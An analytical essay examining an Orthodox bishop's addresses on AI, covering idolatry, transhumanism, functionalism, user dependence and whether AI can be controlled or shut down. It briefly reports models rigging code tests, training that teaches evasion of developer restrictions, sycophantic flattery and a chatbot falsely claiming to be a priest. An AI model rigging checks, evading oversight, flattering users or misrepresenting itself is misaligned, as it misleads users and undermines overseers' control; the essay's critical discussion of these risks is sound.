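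### An idol in our own image

In the 2019 address, Nikolaos said that making an exact human likeness and then worshipping and obeying it is morbid and arrogant as well as idolatrous. Idol worshippers believed in a god and represented it in some material. Vougiouklakis describes a robot at a Buddhist temple in Kyoto that would fit this older pattern. It has chanted scriptures since 2019, and believers hold that Kannon, the deity of mercy, inhabits it. But a humanlike AI represents only its makers. Nikolaos says it is "in our image", so in worshipping it we worship ourselves. He drew a similar contrast in the 2025 address, saying that the old persecutors and heretics offended the true God but did not deny God.

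Nikolaos's contrast with older idols is too neat, because biblical writers already mocked idols as human products. In Isaiah 44 a carpenter burns half a log to cook dinner and prays to the other half. Psalm 115 adds that those who make idols become like them. This would serve Nikolaos better than his contrast, because he fears that people who build thinking machines will come to see themselves as machines.

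Other Orthodox writers also speak of idols. Kornarakis, in *Artificial intelligence and the contemporary human being*, sees a tendency to create a "new anthropomorphic idol", and Doxastakis warns that technology without love becomes an idol. But Doxastakis regards technical creativity as part of the human calling to create with God. Nikolaos is much more suspicious of people's motives. He writes that they build AI because they are dissatisfied with human beings as God made them and want to correct their Creator. He groups AI with genetic and neural techniques, says that none of these are cures, and adds gender reassignment to the group. He sees an "arrogant atheism" behind them all.

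This is the weakest part of his argument. British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023, and that is plainly medicine. His own article also contains a counterexample. After 17 doctors had failed over three years to explain a boy's chronic pain, his mother gave ChatGPT his symptoms and scan findings. It produced a diagnosis, and the doctors agreed with it. Nikolaos tells the story to illustrate the program's unique capabilities. But the mother was trying to help her son, not to replace God, and many people who build such systems presumably have equally ordinary motives.

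### The transhuman and theosis

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, and some hope to copy a human mind into a computer. Nikolaos told the bishops in 2019 that such copying would destroy every trace of self-determination by subjecting the mind to a mechanism. He called it a fantasy for now, but said it already shapes people's hopes. He asks what this "material and perishable" being has to do with theosis, or union with God.

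In three texts Nikolaos quotes Gregory the Theologian, a fourth-century archbishop of Constantinople, who urged his hearers not to remain what they are but, in a literal translation, to "become what we once were". Nikolaos takes this to mean the human being of Genesis 1, in God's image and likeness. He adds that people need to overcome their sinfulness, not surpass their natural traits. Christ promised in John 14:12 that believers would do greater works than his own, and Nikolaos takes these to be the works that make a person holy, not the construction of an artificially intelligent human.

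Gregory, too, tells people not to stay as they are, so discontent with the human condition cannot be what is wrong with transhumanism, although Nikolaos often writes as if it were. Gregory and the transhumanists differ in what they want to change. A better memory or a longer life would not make anyone less selfish, and on the Orthodox view selfishness is a more basic problem than forgetfulness or age. But neither improvement would obviously hinder theosis, and Nikolaos does not explain why a person could not want them as well as theosis.

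Vougiouklakis has a better argument against copying minds. He holds that a person is a unity of body and soul, and that the Resurrection came to repair the break between them. Putting a mind in a computer would make that break permanent. When Nikolaos compares people with machines, he says little about the body and argues mainly from the inner life, which is much harder to observe.

### Man as a "biological machine"

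In both the 2019 address and the ChatGPT article, Nikolaos calls man a "complex intelligent biological machine" with exceptional abilities, and says that this is how people can build digital likenesses of themselves. Yet two pages later he attacks the view that man is a biological machine with a beginning and a definitive end, calling it demeaning.

The 2019 Greek text suggests a way to reconcile the two passages. The word translated as "intelligent" is the adjective from *euphyia*, so he may mean that people are machines in their cleverness but also have a nous. The demeaning picture would then be that a human being is *only* a machine and death is the end. His warning at the Odeon against seeing people as merely thinking machines fits this reading. He never states it explicitly, though, and a reader could fairly conclude that the two passages contradict each other.

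After this reconciliation, Nikolaos can no longer argue that AI lacks will, consciousness and a nous because it is a machine. If a biological machine can have them, being a machine does not rule them out. He has to argue instead that God gave them to human beings and has not given them to computers.

### The functionalist objection

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind would challenge him on this point. They define a mental state by its role. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature distressed and eager to escape, whatever the creature is made of. Suppose surgeons replaced a woman's brain cells one at a time with chips that did the same work. She would go on caring for her children and regretting her mistakes. By the end her brain would be made of chips, yet it is hard to name the moment at which she would have stopped being a person.

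Much of what Nikolaos says a machine lacks is also something people do. Someone who repents, for example, recognises a wrong, regrets it, makes amends and behaves differently afterwards. A functionalist can agree that ChatGPT in 2023 did none of this. But if a machine did all of it for years, with the right inner processes as well as the right words, the functionalist would ask what was still missing.

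Doxastakis gives an Orthodox reply, that there is no "who" behind a machine's actions. He relies on an old distinction between *ousia*, what a thing is, and *hypostasis*, the particular one who exists. Theologians used it to explain how Father, Son and Holy Spirit are three but share one nature. A complete list of abilities describes what a being is like, but two people with identical abilities would still be two people. On this view personhood is not an ability, so no machine could acquire it by improving.

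Vougiouklakis offers a different reason to distrust tests that judge personhood by function. He holds that a human being is human from conception, even without brain activity, and he connects this with the debates on abortion and euthanasia. If a person is whatever performs certain functions, an embryo or a permanently unconscious patient may not count. Many people who reject his view of embryos would still want to protect the patient. But this shows at most that a being can be a person without those functions, which leaves open whether a machine that had all of them would be a person.

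The reply about the "who" is more fundamental, but it does not explain how anyone could tell that a machine has no "who". Doxastakis points out that an AI's apparent autonomy comes from human programming and intention. A functionalist will answer that people owe their abilities to genes and upbringing, which they did not choose either. The Orthodox answer depends on the belief that God calls each human being into existence as a unique person. It is a good answer for someone who shares that belief, but for anyone else it is a competing premise and does not refute functionalism.

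At the Odeon, Nikolaos mentioned the legal debate over whether machines could be moral persons, to whom people have duties and who are responsible for their own mistakes, but he took no side. He seems aware of how far his starting point is from other people's. In the 2025 address he told the bishops that their listeners may not understand what they mean by a human being made in God's image.

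## Dependence on AI, control of it and the Church's response

Nikolaos worries about how a clever machine affects its users, whether or not it understands anything. In the ChatGPT article, he describes how people become dependent on it. Its vast knowledge and quick answers impress them at first. Then they come to feel that they are talking to an enchanting partner of unsurpassable cleverness, and they start to admire it and submit to it. Convenience adds to the dependence, because people enjoy using a program that makes daily life easier.

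His evidence for this is weak. He points to mobile phones, which he says already make people completely dependent, and to ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. But ChatGPT was free and easy to try, so its growth is evidence of its appeal rather than of addiction.

### The paradox of trust

In the 2019 address, Nikolaos asked the bishops how true the "paradox of artificial intelligence" was. This is the idea that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes cleverer, because people will trust it more, perhaps even more than they trust human ability. He feared that once a machine had more authority than a human being, its worth would crush human worth.

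People sensibly trust a calculator over their own arithmetic, but trust becomes dangerous when it exceeds a machine's reliability, which can happen even as the machine improves. Users will check the work of a program that gets one answer in ten wrong, but most will stop checking if it gets only one in a thousand wrong, and the rare mistake will get through. There may still be less harm overall because there are far fewer mistakes, so the paradox is a real possibility but not a general rule.

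Nikolaos also assumes that people trust a machine because it is clever, but people also trust a machine that flatters them. Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers made people surer that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make peace. They still trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

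### The harms he names

In the Odeon speech, Nikolaos warns of addiction, unconditional dependence, withdrawal from other people, the wasting away of independent thought, the loss of *autexousion* (self-determination), deception and enslavement to fantasies. He also fears that automated systems will take over important medical, judicial, employment, economic and political decisions. He wants AI to help the doctor, the judge and the politician without replacing them, but admits that this is not so easy.

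*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) provides some evidence on emotional dependence. Fang and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Those who trusted it more also tended to be more dependent. This fits Nikolaos's account, but participants chose how long to use the program, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Average use was also only about five minutes a day.

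Among heavy users, the researchers linked non-personal conversations, such as requests for practical help, to greater dependence. This supports his remark about convenience and suggests that a person doesn't have to treat a chatbot as a friend to become dependent on it.

The evidence on loss of skill is stronger. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction, 1,443 in all. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. Still, the result is close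 to what Nikolaos fears, since the doctors kept their jobs and authority but seem to have lost some of their skill.

Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, published as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than pupils without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice, and the researchers found no significant harm in the exam. This supports Nikolaos's concern that AI weakens thought, but also suggests that much of the damage is avoidable.

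Nikolaos says little about how a dependent user might recover. Panagiotopoulos, in *Artificial intelligence as a challenge for Christian Orthodox Ethos*, also warns of digital dependency and idolised machines, and recommends discernment, vigilance and an ascetic spirit. This advice is useful because the Church already teaches people to fast. According to a footnote to the 2019 address, Georgios Lekkas, a priest who advised the Church of Greece's office at the European Union, wanted laws against AI systems that people could hardly tell from human beings. Such laws might interrupt the first step in the sequence Nikolaos describes, although a plainly mechanical assistant could still make its users lazy.

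### From the designer's folly to the machine's power

In 2019, and again in the ChatGPT article, Nikolaos said the danger lies in the possible "spiritual folly" of AI's designer, not in AI itself. The English version uses "intellectual folly", which suggests incompetence, but he means something closer to the opposite, a designer who may be brilliant and still want the wrong things.

The Turkish experiment fits this view well, since both chatbots ran on the same model but differed in design. But Nikolaos was already worried about the machine too. In the same article he predicted that GPT-5 would probably be very hard to control or produce knowledge nobody could understand. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months before the Odeon speech, and people did not lose control of it.

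At the Odeon he no longer mentioned the designer's folly. He focused instead on AI's power to impose itself, which he said is so great that AI will dominate people if they fail to master it. This warning leaves out the possibility that a few people will use AI to dominate the rest. He had described something similar in 2019, when he told the bishops that "unseen and unknown centres" with hidden intentions manage people's lives through their phones.

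Nikolaos still attached a moral condition to controlling AI. In his view, control cannot come from brain implants, from decisions based on economic interest, or from a declining society sunk in corruption scandals, a pointed remark in a speech to politicians. It requires an intelligence greater than the one that invented AI, combined with virtue, so people must first control themselves.

### Why control may be impossible

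Nikolaos names three capabilities that make AI dangerous:

- It can program, reproduce and improve itself.
- It can reach almost every service on the planet through the internet.
- It can communicate with other AI systems, exchange information with them and upgrade itself with new algorithms.

He said that AI already had all three and that people were using it without broad consent or any protocol for control. The claim that there was no protocol is an exaggeration, because the EU's AI Act was already law and leading laboratories had published safety policies, though these measures may not be adequate.

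The capabilities are real, at least in part. Developers already use AI to write code for new AI systems, but people still direct that work, so AI does not yet improve itself on its own. AI agents can also browse the web and use online services, but passwords and other safeguards keep them out of many, so "almost every service" overstates their access.

Developers also connect agents so they can divide a job and pass results to one another. This is useful, but one agent may accept another's mistake and build on it before any person notices.

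Nikolaos then gives three reasons why control may be unattainable. The first is that people cannot restrict a tool that has learned to overcome every restriction, but he gives no evidence that any AI has learned this. Developers train models to complete tasks and also to refuse some of them. Training a model to succeed at tasks can teach it to get around obstacles, including ones its developers wanted to keep, but this does not mean it can overcome every one.

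He also says people cannot defeat an intelligence able to use the computing power of every device on the internet. This is the weakest of the three reasons. Hackers do hijack devices in large numbers, but the roughly 600,000 cameras, routers and similar machines that the Mirai malware took over in 2016 were a tiny fraction of those on the internet. The largest AI models also need specialised chips with very fast connections between them, so hijacked phones would run one very slowly, if at all.

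His remaining reason is much better: nobody can shut out an algorithm once it has spread everywhere online. The Conficker worm, for example, appeared in 2008 and was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later. Companies that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. But a copied file does nothing until somebody runs it, and the owners of the most powerful private models can still switch off the computers that run them.

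Nikolaos concludes that stopping a system that had spread would require abolishing the internet, turning off every computer, shutting down the world's electricity and reformatting everything. He rightly calls this catastrophic. But people could also limit what a system can reach, watch what it does and cut off particular computers, though these measures are imperfect and a much cleverer system might defeat them. His argument is a good reason to act before a dangerous system spreads, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible.

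It also creates a problem for his idea of human worth. He says that controlling AI will reveal the unsurpassable value of human beings, but then says that they may be unable to control it. If they failed, he would surely not conclude that they had been worth less all along, because he believes their worth comes from God.

### His use of Nick Bostrom

Nikolaos cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* for the most extreme form of the danger. By his account, Bostrom says people should act on the assumption that they will have no way to control the goals of a superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than any person. Such an AI might then treat humans as humans have treated less intelligent species, which they tamed, subdued or wiped out.

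Bostrom compares people with less intelligent species and doubts that anyone could keep a superintelligence locked up, but he does not say that its goals are beyond control. He argues that people should give it the right goals in advance, so that it would be safe even if it escaped, and he says he is fairly optimistic that they can. He suggests building an AI that uses its intelligence to learn what people value, since nobody could write all of it down.

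Nikolaos therefore makes Bostrom sound more hopeless than he is. This is odd, because the solution Nikolaos offers in the next paragraph of the speech is very close to Bostrom's.

Bostrom also says that switching off a system may be hard once people depend on it, and asks where the internet's off switch is. This point would have connected Nikolaos's two worries, because dependence can make control harder even if the machine does not rebel. For example, a hospital that could no longer work without AI would be reluctant to turn it off even if the switch worked perfectly.

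### Catechising the algorithm

At the Odeon, Nikolaos said that people should not confront a machine more powerful than themselves. He said they had given it cleverness and should now teach it moral principles, including "mechanical humility", expressing love, doing good and being unable to do evil. He suggested that the Church might help with this training instead of keeping its distance.

AI companies already do something similar. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described one method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model answers a request, criticises its answer using a written principle and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, and the developers use these choices to train it further.

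OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the company's written principles for how its models should behave, including on honesty, avoiding harm and whose instructions to follow when they conflict. The public document also gives reasons for many of its rules, which can guide a model in cases the rules do not cover. Nikolaos likewise wants the machine to learn principles "and not simply thoughts".

OpenAI wants its models to do what developers and users ask, within firm limits that the company sets, while Nikolaos puts the good first. His approach has an advantage because a user may intend something bad, but people disagree about what is good. Nikolaos sees an arrogant atheism behind gene editing and gender reassignment, and many people would not want a chatbot that had learned this view from him.

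He also wants certainty that a machine *cannot* do evil, which no laboratory can offer. Even advanced models sometimes cheat on tasks, for example by rigging a test of their code instead of fixing the code. Certainty is even harder to obtain if, as he argues, AI can overcome every restriction and reprogram itself, because it could then discard its catechism too. Bostrom would answer that a system that really has good goals would not want to lose them, since it would then do less good. This is reasonable, but it depends on getting the goals right first, and a system with bad goals would have the same reason to keep them.

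It is also hard to see how anyone could teach such a machine love and humility, since Nikolaos had written that it could not contain morality or virtues even in its ideal form. He is best read as wanting a safe tool rather than a virtuous agent, because on his account of autexousion virtue requires the ability to do evil. The word "mechanical" before "humility" suggests that he sees the difference.

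This reading removes the contradiction but leaves a practical problem. Unlike a lock, which can be safe without judging anything, a system that advises doctors and judges has to recognise harm in situations its makers never imagined. Yet in 2019 Nikolaos told the bishops that machines could not make moral decisions. He needs to allow that a machine can make good moral judgments without being a moral person. He never says so, but it would fit well with what he says elsewhere about cleverness without a nous.

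### The ten proposals

In the 2025 address, Nikolaos's first proposal for the Church is to understand exactly what AI is, how it affects people, and which parts of it justify enthusiasm or fear. His second is to avoid looking for conspiracies behind it, without becoming indifferent, and to recognise that history is repeating itself as the Bible describes. The warning about conspiracies is useful in Greece, where some believers have feared that electronic identity cards carry the number of the beast from the Book of Revelation. His own 2019 reference to "unseen and unknown centres" could easily have encouraged such fears.

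Archbishop Makarios of Australia had taken a similar position in November 2024. According to Orthodoxia News Agency, he believed the Church should study AI closely and join the debate about its limits, without fear or sterile rejection.

The third proposal is to use modern technology in the Church's administration, social work and pastoral care, relying mainly on young people who know it. The fourth is to build "our own algorithm" and catechise it so that it does only good. This differs from his proposal at the Odeon, where he wanted the Church to help train AI in general. A Church chatbot might help believers, but it would not restrain anyone else's AI.

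In April 2024 the American organisation Catholic Answers launched "Father Justin", a chatbot in the form of a priest, to explain Catholic teaching. The chatbot told users it was a real priest and appeared to grant one of them absolution. Within days the organisation removed the chatbot's clerical title. Nikolaos's sixth proposal, to protect the Church's sacramental life from "emotional illusions", would be a good rule for carrying out his fourth.

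His other proposals are mostly about the Church's own life. He wants it to express its theology in clear modern language, emphasise prayer, live with signs and grace instead of talking about miracles, and trust that it has God's answers to every evil. The English version includes "every plot from the left" among these evils. In Greek church usage, an attack "from the left" is an open one, as opposed to a temptation disguised as something good, though the phrase sounds political in English.

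The tenth proposal is that the Church exists to confess the faith in history, not to overturn developments, however bad they may be. The English version calls the Church a "headword", as in a dictionary, and the published Greek has the same word, *lemma*. This is almost certainly a slip for *leimma*, which sounds the same and means "remnant", Paul's word in Romans 11:5 for the few who stay faithful. So Nikolaos seems to expect that the Church may be a small minority in the world AI produces.

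### Worse than persecutions and heresies

This expectation helps explain why he thought AI might be a greater challenge than persecutions and heresies. He argued that persecutors and heretics did not deny God, whereas people who deify technology no longer see God at all. A Roman judge and a Christian martyr, for example, disagreed about which god to worship but both understood what worship was. Nikolaos fears that people who hear the Church's message will soon lack even the ideas they would need to disagree with it.

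This is wrong about the twentieth century. The Soviet state promoted atheism and killed tens of thousands of clergy in the 1930s. Albania, which borders Greece, declared itself an atheist state in 1967 and closed every church and mosque. These persecutors did deny God, and they also used prisons and firing squads. It is also hard to blame AI for a loss of belief that began long before it. He has a better case if he means that AI could make unbelief more attractive, and he qualified his claim with "perhaps".

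He ended by warning that only a Church whose life matches its teaching will persuade anyone. Otherwise, he said, AI will dominate the world and impose itself on the Church too, and its god will seem truer and more convincing than the Church's.

According to the communiqué published by Orthodoxia News Agency, the Hierarchy "approved" Nikolaos's presentation. A press summary on the English page says the Hierarchy unanimously approved his proposal, but the communiqué mentions neither a unanimous vote nor the adoption of the ten points. It uses the word "decides" for another item that day, the status of monks, so the bishops seem to have endorsed the presentation without making it policy. The communiqué gives no timetable for the proposals and names nobody to build the algorithm.
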